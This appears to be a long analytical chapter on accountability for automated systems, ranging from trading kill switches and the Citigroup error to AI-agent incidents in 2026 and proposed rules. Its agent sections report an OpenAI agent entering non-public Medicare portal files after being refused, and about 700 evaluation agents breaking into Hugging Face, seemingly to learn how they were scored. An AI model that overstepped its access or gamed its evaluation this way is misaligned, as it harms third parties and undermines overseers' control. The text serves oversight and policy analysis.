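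While the algorithm is trading, the firm must monitor it in real time. The firm must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every market. To do this, it must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have been enough for Knight, since its router would have kept sending new ones. The regulation therefore also requires testing to ensure that a firm can switch off the algorithm itself where necessary.

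Under the EU rules, the firm must assess its algorithms, controls and lines of responsibility every year. It must test whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades of the previous six months. The risk department writes a report, the internal auditors check it, and senior management approves it. The firm must then correct any faults listed in the report. The EU rules divide responsibility among several departments, while the American rule requires the chief executive to sign for it.

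A firm that buys its software is still fully responsible for meeting these duties. It can't defend itself to a regulator by pointing out that another company made the software or decided how to use it, as Workday does in response to job applicants.

A firm also cannot avoid the rules by having a person approve each order. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, states that a firm is engaged in algorithmic trading if an algorithm sets the timing, price or quantity of an order, even if a trader authorises the order before it goes out. This closes a potential loophole in the EU's definition of algorithmic trading, which refers to "limited or no human intervention" and could have been read as narrowly as the word "solely" in the GDPR. The briefing is not binding, but supervisors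 who follow it need not determine how much the trader really contributed, a question that occupied the Amsterdam courts for years in the case of Uber's reviewers.

### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

Citigroup's London trading arm had limits that could block orders and warnings that a trader could dismiss. An error on 2 May 2022 tested both. Two British regulators fined the firm two years later. Most of what follows comes from the *Final Notice* (2024) issued by one of them, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

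A trader who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for the value in dollars. Each unit was worth thousands of dollars, so the system created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. A price feed was unavailable that day, a public holiday in Britain, and the system used a default price of −1. The one field the trader checked therefore showed −58,000,000, as the trader expected.

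| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| What the trader meant to sell | – | $58m |
| Basket the trader entered | 349 | $444bn |
| Refused by hard blocks | 58 | $248bn |
| Sent on after the trader confirmed | 291 | $196bn |
| Refused because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Passed to the selling algorithm | 284 | $189bn |
| Suspended while selling was under way | 242 | $163bn |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6bn |
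| Sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4bn |
| Citigroup's loss | – | $48m |

A trader can't override a hard block, which refuses an order, but can dismiss the warning that a soft block produces. Citigroup's system put both kinds of message into one pop-up box with 711 lines, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, 65 of the lines were hard blocks. The trader dismissed all the others with one click, without scrolling down. A second box then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, which was over 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK".

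The second box displayed the correct total, so better information would not necessarily have helped. People learn to click past warnings that usually turn out to be unimportant, and Citigroup's traders were used to dismissing them. After an earlier incident in November 2020, another trader had told the bank that such pop-ups appeared frequently because of problems with market data.

The hard blocks didn't depend on the trader's attention, but they applied only to individual orders worth more than $2 billion or for more than 200 million shares. The average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have stopped every order. London had only a soft block on the total, at $100 million. Because of the missing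 price feed, the trader was warned that the system could not find the basket's value. A safer system would block any order whose value it can't calculate.

The selling algorithm limited the damage because it was designed to spread its sales over the day. At 9:07, eleven minutes after sending the orders, the trader noticed an unexpected position and traced it to the basket. By the time the trader managed to cancel the orders at 9:10, the algorithm had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had received. A person can intervene in time when a system works this slowly, but Knight's system traded too fast for its staff to do the same.

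Citigroup also employed people to watch for such errors, but none of them was the first to find this one. The usual monitoring team was on leave. The desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff rang colleagues and checked newswires to find out why the market was falling. Another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 notices that the system had suspended an order. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket.

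Within eleven days Citigroup had added the missing $4 billion block in London and cut the limit for individual orders to $250 million. The new block would still let through a mistaken basket of $3.9 billion, 67 times what the trader meant to sell. A firm has to set a hard limit above its largest legitimate trade, so it also needs warnings to catch smaller mistakes.

Citigroup had known for years that its controls were weak. The Prudential Regulation Authority had raised concerns repeatedly since 2018. In August 2020 the bank's internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders had good reason to dismiss soft warnings on the system involved. On another system, traders changed a limit on the size of quotes about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, including 31 increases.

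In another incident, in May 2021, a limit and its alarm failed together. A software change accidentally switched off Citigroup's check for duplicate orders, and the bank began sending orders for one company's shares at about 600 a second. Monitoring staff received no alert because the check that should have triggered it was off. The exchange noticed the problem before Citigroup did, and the bank had generated over a million orders by the time its staff stopped them.

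The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million, each after a 30% discount for settling. The combined £61.6 million was more than the trading loss, unlike in Knight's case. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, describes the case as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

### Whether firms keep their limits in order

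Recent inspections suggest that most trading firms now have the required limits, but that some manage them poorly. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. But in some firms nobody had clearly recorded who was responsible for the controls, or compliance staff did not understand them well. Some firms tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions, and those that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendor's tests.

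Ten firms are a small sample, and the FCA started from their self-assessments, although it then requested data and met with firms. Knight's self-assessment had also been favourable. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA's response to a freedom of information request, disclosed that the regulator had required two firms to attest that they were making progress.

ESMA and national regulators carried out a broader check of pre-trade controls in 2024, following a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries in which Citigroup's algorithm sold some of its shares. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that most firms had built these controls into their trading, but that practices differed and were "not always robust".

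ESMA's February 2026 briefing addresses several weaknesses like those at Citigroup. ESMA states that hard blocks are compulsory, and that a block does not count as hard if a trader or trading desk can override it. Traders should also be unable to get round a block by splitting a large order into smaller ones, and any change to a hard limit should involve the risk and compliance departments. For soft warnings, ESMA recommends that traders should have to dismiss them actively, such as by retyping the order, and that several warnings together should alert the monitoring staff. If Citigroup's trader had retyped the order, the figure might well have gone into the right field.

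The briefing also covers trading systems that use machine learning. A firm may adjust such a system many times, with each change too small to require a new test, until it behaves quite differently from the version the firm tested. ESMA expects firms to guard against this and advises them to consider testing again after retraining a system. It also expects them to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. A cap on total exposure is especially useful here because it works even if nobody can explain why the system placed an order.

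### How far trading limits transfer to other decisions

Trading software can calculate what an order puts at risk before sending it, by multiplying price by quantity, without assessing whether the trade is a good one. A benefits system has no comparable figure for the harm of stopping a payment, which depends on the family's savings, rent and health. But it can count the payments it stops, and a cap on that number limits the harm even when the system can't identify which suspensions are wrong. If HMRC had capped its first Child Benefit rollout at 500 suspensions until staff had checked the results, about 295 eligible families would have lost their payments at the error rate it later found, instead of roughly 14,000.

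Such a cap limits how many people a fault can harm, but not how badly it harms each of them. A trading firm can choose a total loss it can afford because a dollar lost on one share is the same as a dollar lost on another. Evictions are not interchangeable in this way, so there is no equivalent way to set an acceptable total for them.

Trading firms also lose their own money when a limit fails, so they have a reason to set one even without a regulator. An agency saves money when it wrongly stops a benefit, so it has less reason to choose a low cap. A legislature or outside regulator would probably have to set the cap, and Knight's failure suggests that somebody would also have to test it.

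A stop function also works well outside trading where doing nothing is the safer course. When DEWR's Secretary paused cancellations in Australia, people kept their income. Pausing a social network's removal of posts is riskier because it would leave incitement to violence online along with harmless posts.

Regulators can usually identify the firm behind a trade, and EU firms must be able to trace each order to an algorithm and a person or desk. Benefit agencies and large employers could keep equally good records by linking each decision to the version of the rule that produced it and the person who approved that version. They already know whose case they are deciding and which system they used, so the main obstacle is that few laws require such records.

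Reversing a decision is harder outside trading. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have a policy for cancelling orders and completed transactions, though Knight's loss shows that cancellation is not a complete remedy even in trading. An agency can pay back a benefit it wrongly stopped, but it can't undo the weeks a family spent without the money. Nobody can recall a confidential file once strangers have copied it, so a cap of 500 files, or even of one, would be little protection. AI agents therefore need permissions and stopping points that prevent them from opening or sending such a file at all.

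## AI agents that act on other people's systems: the Medicare portal and other incidents of 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running an AI agent to research public spending on medicine when the agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website. OpenAI had not intended this and did not notice it for almost eight weeks. The website belonged to Services Australia, which had run Robodebt under its earlier name and now had to find out what another organisation's software had done.

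### How one instruction becomes many actions

The Robodebt software applied a fixed rule to records the government already held, whereas an AI agent receives a goal and works out the steps itself. If a user asks how much Australia spends on medicines, the agent may search the web, open dozens of sites, fill in query forms, download tables and write code to combine them. The user approves few of these steps and could not have listed them all beforehand.

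A small risk at each step adds up over a long task. If each action has a one in 1,000 chance of going beyond what the user authorised, a task with 200 independent actions has about an 18% chance of doing so at least once. Developers also run agents an enormous number of times to train and test them. If only one run in 100 million ends in an intrusion, a billion runs will produce about ten.

An agent's actions can affect people who have never dealt with the user or the developer. Benefit claimants knew which agency had stopped their money, and Uber's drivers had a contract with Uber. Services Australia, by contrast, had not asked OpenAI for anything and did not know that an agent had opened its files.

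### The Medicare portal, from access to announcement

Australia's Medicare is public health insurance for everyone, unlike the American scheme of the same name. Researchers use its statistics portal to get aggregate figures. In November 2026 the government gave Parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the portal incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on them for its timeline.

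The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), it gained access to the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said that the data included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records.

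The public learned of the incident 97 days later.

| Period in 2026 | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia had noticed the access. |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI had recorded the incident but had not told Services Australia. |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | Services Australia had received OpenAI's email, but the Prime Minister's office did not know. |
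| 19 to 24 September | 5 | The Prime Minister's office knew, but the public did not. |

OpenAI found the access in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Reading a billion runs at one minute each would take a person more than 8,000 working years, so OpenAI must have used software to pick out the suspicious ones.

It then emailed a report of the incident to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for public tip-offs about security faults. The email arrived at 2.42am on a Thursday, and staff found it in their daily check on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the fault the following Tuesday. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it four days after that.

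OpenAI offered a briefing and evidence in its email, and an inbox for reporting faults was a defensible place to send it. But the company had better channels. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is unclear whether Altman knew of the incident then.

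A law that required notice within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the email forward by 26 days, to 15 August, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. It could even reward carelessness, since a company that seldom checks its agents' activity discovers less and has less to report. Such a law would therefore also need to require companies to monitor their agents.

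OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company now monitors models in real time during testing and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in an unplanned way. He said this allowed OpenAI to tell the government of New South Wales about another unauthorised access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). That is much shorter than the earlier 83 days, but it is one case and the figure comes from the company.

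Website owners may find it hard to recognise an intrusion. In September, Marles said that OpenAI's agents had also visited three other Australian sites, including the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, and that these visits appeared "entirely normal". The state's premier has since reportedly said that an OpenAI agent accessed a research database at the bureau. If both men meant the same visit, Marles's assessment was wrong.

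### How OpenAI answered for the incident

OpenAI both built and ran the agent, so the problem of many hands hardly arose. It could not blame a customer, as Workday blames employers, and it did not try to. Kwon appeared before the committee on 6 October and said, "We are sorry and we know we have work to do" (quoted in Dynamic Business, *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*).

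The hearing met most of Bovens's conditions for accountability, although the committee could only recommend new laws, not impose a penalty. On 12 October the committee wrote to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, advising the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee also wanted the government to immediately review how it protects its own data.

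OpenAI will probably face no punishment for the access itself. The Australian Federal Police told the committee that they had not started investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics states that the agent broke no current law, but the police's answer doesn't establish that. Still, computer crimes usually require that a person intended the access, and OpenAI says no one did.

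The government's rapid review was carried out by six government bodies, including Services Australia, whose own systems had missed the breach. Albanese had said that investigators would also ask why government systems failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but it did not publish the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The details of the unread email and the nine-day delay are public largely because a senator, Fatima Payman, requested the correspondence.

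Albanese called the incident "minor" for personal privacy, and the evidence so far supports him. The delay would have mattered much more if the agent had copied patient records, because the patients would have gone three months without a chance to protect themselves.

### Hugging Face: who finds out and who investigates

OpenAI found the Medicare access because of a more serious incident. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report of August 2026. It then began the review of past activity that revealed the Medicare access. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, OpenAI might not have looked for others.

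Neither victims nor developers can be relied on to notice these incidents. Hugging Face noticed before the developer did, but it is a technology company whose staff know how to look for an intruder. The developer noticed first in the Medicare case, where the portal was an old system whose data is now due to move to a better protected platform. A small clinic or a town council would probably notice less than either victim. Developers can search their own records, but outsiders have to trust them to do it. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the July attack. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the Australian committee that it had found no similar cases on Australian sites.

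On 26 August OpenAI published its report on the attack, as did METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study the risks of advanced AI. METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that these agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

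Hugging Face could not have established this alone. A victim can examine its own servers to see what an intruder touched, but the developer holds the agents' instructions and the reasoning they wrote as they worked. METR's investigation covered the agents' reasoning and collaboration, so it must have used such records.

Investigators who depend on a developer's records see only what the developer kept and agreed to share. METR and Redwood have no legal power to demand documents or question staff, so they can't rule out that something is missing. Even complete records would not settle why the agents acted as they did. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. METR's counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than its conclusion about the agents' purpose.

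### Permissions, stopping points and repair in 63 public documents

OpenAI had records of what its agents did long before anyone acted on them. Shi and DiFranzo found the same imbalance in the 63 public documents about agents that they studied, which showed records far more often than stopping points or ways to repair or challenge an effect. Forty documents clearly showed control over the tools an agent can use, but only 4 clearly showed checks independent of the agent. Only one showed a clear way to challenge an action, and it was about designing AI systems in general and did not describe an agent.

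Most documents mentioned stopping points, independent checks and repair in some form. Forty of the 63 described stopping points only partially, such as human review with no indication of when it took place. Thirty clearly recognised that agents affect third parties, but few explained how those people would find out or object.

Shi and DiFranzo picked documents with enough technical detail to study, so their sample probably makes agents look better documented than they usually are. A second coder might have drawn the line between "clear" and "partial" differently.

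Shi and DiFranzo propose following one action through seven stages to see whether the controls connect from one stage to the next. Suppose a customer tells an airline's AI agent to cancel a trip, and the booking also includes a colleague's seat. The table compares what should happen in this case with what happened at the Medicare portal.

| Stage | Cancelling a shared booking | The Medicare portal |
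|---|---|---|
| Permission | The customer may cancel her own seat, though the agent's login lets it cancel both. | OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. |
| Action | The agent sends the cancellation. | The agent retrieved non-public files. |
| Trace | The airline records the request, the cancellation and the policy that applied. | OpenAI kept records that later revealed the access. |
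| Checkpoint | Before cancelling, the system shows the customer both names and the fare she will lose. | The agent carried on after the portal had refused it information. |
| Validation | A separate program checks whether the colleague has agreed. | OpenAI identified the problem in August, in a retrospective review. |
| Recovery | The airline restores the seat or pays compensation. | Services Australia could repair the portal but could not undo the disclosure. |
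| Contestation | The colleague receives a notice, a reference number and a way to object. | Services Australia could object only once OpenAI had told it, in September. |

Shi and DiFranzo want each action to have an identifier that affected people can quote, so that the airline can find the right record when the colleague complains. Unlike a regulator tracing a trade, a website owner who finds a strange visit in the site's logs has no reliable way to learn which company's agent made it.

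The checkpoint has to come before the action, even though it appears later in the list, and it has to be specific. If the agent only asks "Shall I proceed?", the customer may agree without realising that her colleague will lose a seat.

### Why supervising agents wears down the supervisor

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that having agents ask permission more often makes supervision worse. (Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, though their argument concerns the ordinary use of agents, not the July attack.) Agents already ask users to approve many steps, and users want the task finished. After enough harmless requests, users stop paying attention to what they are approving, which is known as approval fatigue.

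The time that approvals take adds to the pressure. If an agent asks for approval 300 times a day and the user spends 30 seconds on each request, approvals take her two and a half hours. To judge a request properly, she also has to remember the agent's plan, what it has already done and what the next step might affect. Agents produce this information faster than she can read it. Experienced programmers cope by assuming that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

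The second part of the argument is about skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to handle only the difficult failures while taking away the daily practice that would prepare them. Mitchell and colleagues expect the same with agents. A programmer who no longer writes code gets worse at spotting mistakes in it, and a beginner who starts with an agent may never learn to. They add that developers train models partly on people's feedback, so careless approval could shape how later agents behave.

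The evidence about attention is stronger than the evidence about skill. Citigroup's trader dismissed a long box of warnings without scrolling down, at a bank where such warnings were routine. The evidence about skill comes from other kinds of automation, programmers' own accounts and early studies of tasks such as essay writing, so it is less certain how quickly people who supervise agents lose their judgement.

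It is hard to measure how often users approve requests without reading them. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, just as a lender's frequent agreement with a credit score doesn't. Suppose an employer plants 20 dangerous requests among 1,000 and an employee correctly approves the other 980. Her approval rate is 98.2% if she refuses 18 of the planted requests and 99.8% if she refuses only 2. The rates are similar, but in the second case requiring her approval provides almost no protection. An employer can therefore test whether approval works by counting the planted requests that staff refuse.

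Mitchell and colleagues still want people to supervise agents. They ask developers to interrupt users only at the few points that matter, and to help them see the whole task again before they decide. Employers should rotate supervisors, teach them to recognise fatigue and keep up their skills. Reviewing five requests a day for five minutes each would take 25 minutes, a sixth of the time in the earlier example, and each request would get ten times the attention. But the software would have to pick the right five, so somebody would need to check the steps it didn't flag. These measures would not have helped at the Medicare portal, because the agent was in an internal run and had no user to ask.

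### Setting the limits before the agent starts

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, agree that a person can't usefully follow an agent step by step, but conclude instead that the supervisor should do much of the work before the agent starts. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent answers her letters, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour. She might as well write the replies herself if she had to approve each one, but if she only looked at monthly totals, she would miss a single email that revealed a colleague's unpublished results.

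She therefore starts by writing an agenda, which contains rules, limits, values and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask her. It might forbid the agent to mention unpublished work and require it to forward anything from a journalist. The agent then works within the agenda, and she makes only the decisions she has reserved for herself. Afterwards she reads a record of what the agent did and why, and corrects the agenda for the next round.

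Baum and colleagues describe several ways this can fail. The agenda may leave something out, the system may translate it badly into instructions, the agent may not comply, or the person may inspect the results poorly. The repair depends on which failure occurred. If OpenAI's instructions in June did not cover what to do when a website refuses access, the company needed a better rule. If they did cover it and the agent went ahead anyway, a clearer rule might not have helped, and OpenAI needed a barrier that the model could not get around. Either way, inspection took place too late to protect Services Australia.

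A written agenda works only if the agent follows it, much like the soft warnings in trading. Developers can add hard limits. An agent that only has to read public statistics can work from stored copies of web pages, or use a connection that reaches only approved sites and closes if a site refuses a request. A research agent that may visit only 50 sites will miss useful sources on others, but that seems easy to accept in internal training runs, where nobody is waiting for the answer.

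Moving the work earlier also doesn't remove fatigue. A research head will still get tired if her agent stops to ask her something 100 times a day, or if she has to read long records every evening. Baum and colleagues accept that their method complements live supervision but can't replace it. Its main advantage is that the research head makes the important choices once, with time to think.

They also argue that the person who sets an agent to work owes others an explanation when something goes wrong, even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. This moral duty doesn't by itself make her liable to pay, though some laws now bar a company from arguing that its AI acted alone. The duty applies well to OpenAI, which controlled the agent, the training and the records. It is harder to apply to an ordinary user, who can write careful instructions but can't test whether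 the agent will follow them.

### New duties for developers and who could enforce them

Developers can currently choose whether to tell an Australian agency about an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged this to Parliament and said they would welcome a duty to report, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. Governments and companies have proposed several new duties, which differ most in who could enforce them.

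| Duty | Status | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and safety standards in Australia | The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. | A new AI safety regulator could impose penalties. |
| An Australian offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model | Government departments are considering options. | Police and prosecutors could act if Parliament creates the offence. |
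| Yearly independent audits of developers in Illinois | The duty starts in 2028. | The state could act against a company that breaks its law. |
| The White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors | Six technology companies signed it in September 2026. | Nobody could enforce it in court. |
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Both companies promised this in September 2026. | Only the companies could, unless a law takes over the promise. |

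The Australian plans go furthest, but they are not yet settled. The rapid review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within a fixed time. Albanese then announced that he would make reporting compulsory, though the government has not said how long companies would have to report. Developers would also have to manage serious risks, maintain security controls throughout development and allow independent evaluation.

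The parliamentary committee's final report makes 46 recommendations, including clear deadlines for reporting. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary, points out that the recommendations don't change the law by themselves. The committee also wants to stop regulators from using the information in a compulsory report to penalise the company that made it, though regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they find.

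There is a good argument for this protection, even though it looks generous to companies. Suppose an incident carries a fine of $10 million, and a company that hides it has a 10% chance of being caught. Reporting costs $10 million, whereas hiding costs $1 million on average. To make reporting cheaper, the law would need an extra fine of more than $90 million for concealment. If a prompt report carries no fine, a much smaller penalty for concealment is enough. A careless company could then escape any consequence by reporting quickly, so the regulator's power to investigate separately matters a great deal.

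The proposed criminal offence targets that kind of carelessness. It would apply to a company that failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harm its model went on to cause, so prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended the harm. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, argues for criminal liability because companies this rich are "almost impossible to fine" enough. The fine against Uber suggests that he is too pessimistic about fines where precautions are cheap. The harder problem is deciding which steps were reasonable for a kind of incident that few people had seen before 2026. Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws.

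President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House accord on 29 September, a few weeks before the Australian announcement. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The companies can leave or ignore it without breaking a law. UnitedHealth's members could sue over a promise in their insurance documents, but the owner of a website that an agent breaks into usually has no contract with the developer.

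Embedded evaluators could do more, because they might shorten the time before a company discloses an incident. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting outside evaluators, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. The Australian committee wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. An evaluator with that access at OpenAI could have learned of the Medicare incident by 12 August and told the government four weeks before the company did.

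That would work only if the evaluator were free to tell the government. A company that chooses its evaluators, pays them and binds them to secrecy can also end the arrangement when they become inconvenient. A law could require evaluators to report and protect them from dismissal, but Australia can't easily enforce such a law in San Francisco. The committee suggests that developers who train models abroad could meet the requirement through the network of national AI safety institutes. Its earlier proposal would let developers train models in Australia only if they gave security agencies early access, but it would not cover models trained elsewhere, which can reach Australian websites just as easily.

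Illinois's audits will have the force of law but come only once a year, so they can't replace prompt reporting. They are better suited to checking whether a developer's monitoring works. New York's hiring audits and Europe's audits of social networks show that a company can satisfy an auditor without anyone testing what matters. For agents, the auditor could set up a dummy website with restricted files, have the company run its agents against the site, and measure how long staff take to notice an intrusion and stop the run.

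## Whether rules should wait for agreement on machine consciousness

None of the duties that governments proposed after the Medicare incident depends on whether OpenAI's agent is conscious, meaning that it has subjective experience. A deadline for reporting an intrusion would help the website's owner either way. But consciousness became prominent in the AI debate in 2026, and several writers warned that it would distract lawmakers or give companies an excuse. Letters in the Guardian that year called it a red herring for AI safety.

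### The argument in four steps

The argument behind these warnings runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether an automated decision harms someone, and whether anyone can stop or undo it, depends on what the system does and can do.
2. There is no agreed test for whether a system is conscious.
3. Organisations are already delegating decisions to such systems.
4. Duties should therefore depend on how a system behaves and fall on those who deploy it, without waiting for agreement on consciousness.

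There is little doubt that researchers lack an agreed test for machine consciousness. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, describe how, in 2023, a large team drew up 14 "indicators" of consciousness based on neuroscientific theories. The team found no AI system with more than a few of them, but thought that developers could implement most of the indicators with existing techniques. Even a system with all 14 would not settle the matter, because the list assumes that the right computations are enough for consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks that consciousness requires life, so he could accept every test result and still deny that the machine feels anything. McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, argues that both camps read too much into the evidence and that only agnosticism is justified. The public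 may be just as divided. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026) suggests that some people may come to see AI systems as conscious because they have bonded with them, while others find the idea absurd.

Uncertainty about machine consciousness is not a reason to ignore it. Regulators don't know every side effect of a new drug, but they still treat side effects as relevant. The case for making rules now depends on the claim that harm and control depend on what a system does. A family whose Child Benefit stops, for example, has the same unpaid bills whether or not the software felt anything. If that claim is true, lawmakers can leave the question of consciousness open because no answer would change their rules.

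The claim also seems to hold for much larger dangers. VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, points out that a system would pose an existential risk only if it had both the capability and the objective to destroy humanity. People who assume that a conscious AI would be dangerous are confusing consciousness with intelligence.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, sees a closer connection. In an essay quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Can AI bots become conscious?* (2026), he argued that it may be impossible to control a system that "believes it may be conscious" and has rights of its own. He was criticising Anthropic, a competitor and supplier of Microsoft. Suleyman doesn't think AI can be conscious, so he must be worried about how a system would act if it had learned to claim rights. Developers can test this behaviour without knowing what the system feels, for example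 by checking whether it obeys a command to shut down.

A system's behaviour can show that somebody should have duties, but not who, so placing the duties on deployers requires a separate reason. The usual one is that the deployer chose the system, benefits from it, can stop it and can pay for the damage. This was true of Uber and Knight Capital. It is less true of a small shop that rents an AI agent it can't inspect, so some duties have to fall on developers.

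Lawmakers have not waited for agreement on whether machines are conscious. The rules on drivers, job applicants, online posts and trading don't mention consciousness. The argument that rules shouldn't wait is therefore most useful against organisations that might cite a system's supposed mind to avoid answering for its effects.

### Systems that people treat as agents

Poibeau, in *The Wrong Question?*, accepts that asking whether AI has experiences is legitimate, but thinks the question draws attention away from the institutions people are building around AI. He sees a contradiction in describing AI systems as autonomous agents while governing them as objects that people can always control. This matters for accountability because an organisation can use whichever description suits it. It can advertise an agent that settles complaints by itself, then call the agent a mere tool when a customer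 asks who is responsible for the refund it promised her.

In *Pseudo-Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Prestes (2026) makes more practical proposals. He calls a system pseudo-conscious if it performs functions that people associate with consciousness but there is no good evidence that it experiences anything. Such a system combines different kinds of information, corrects its own mistakes, applies skills from one field in another, appears to pursue goals and behaves consistently across settings. People tend to trust it more than they would an ordinary program, even when they know it is software. Prestes therefore thinks that labeling it as AI is not enough. A system that acts as a tutor or offers emotional support should have a clearly limited role and a way to hand the user over to a responsible human institution.

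Prestes is also concerned about agencies that use one system to write a decision letter, explain the decision and receive the appeal. A claimant may think that someone has considered her case when she has only exchanged messages with software. He would have the agency record who set the system's objectives, which safeguards applied, when a human reviewed the case and how the agency limited the way the system presented itself. He insists that accountability remain with people and institutions.

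These records would be useful, but they don't depend on Prestes's category of pseudo-consciousness. Pseudo-consciousness comes in degrees and he deliberately sets no thresholds, so a regulator could not easily tell which systems it covered. Robodebt misled people with letters and an online form that had no personality. An agency should have to record who set the objectives of even a simple program like that.

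### Liability without intention

Many legal rules depend on what someone knew or intended, which is a problem for an approach based on behaviour. Ayres and Balkin (2024) give defamation as an example in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. Suppose a user asks a language model to list a politician's crimes and it invents several. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. If the model has no intentions, and nobody at the company knew about the statement, there may be no one to hold liable.

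Ayres and Balkin think courts should treat the model more like a product with a faulty design than like a careless journalist. Courts would ask whether the designers took reasonable care in choosing training material, testing the model, filtering harmful output and warning users. If one company trains the model, another adapts it and a third offers it to the public, each has a duty that matches its role. A user who publishes the invented crimes must first take reasonable steps to check them.

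The law already deals with hidden or missing intentions in two ways. It can attribute an intention, as when a court treats someone who knew that an injury was practically certain as having intended it. It can also apply an objective standard, as when a careless driver is liable for failing to drive as a reasonable person would, whatever he was thinking. Ayres and Balkin would use both methods for AI. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and would judge the people who design, maintain and use it by whether they acted reasonably. Where the law already requires more of a person, such as the highest care from someone managing another's money, it should require the same when a program does the work. Otherwise a company could lower its duty of care by replacing an employee with software.

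Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law sometimes requires a real intention. In Counterman v. Colorado, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in cases about online threats to prove that the defendant understood how threatening the messages were. The court feared that people would otherwise avoid lawful speech in case they misjudged what was legal. Ayres and Balkin argue that this concern does not apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and does not hold back out of fear.

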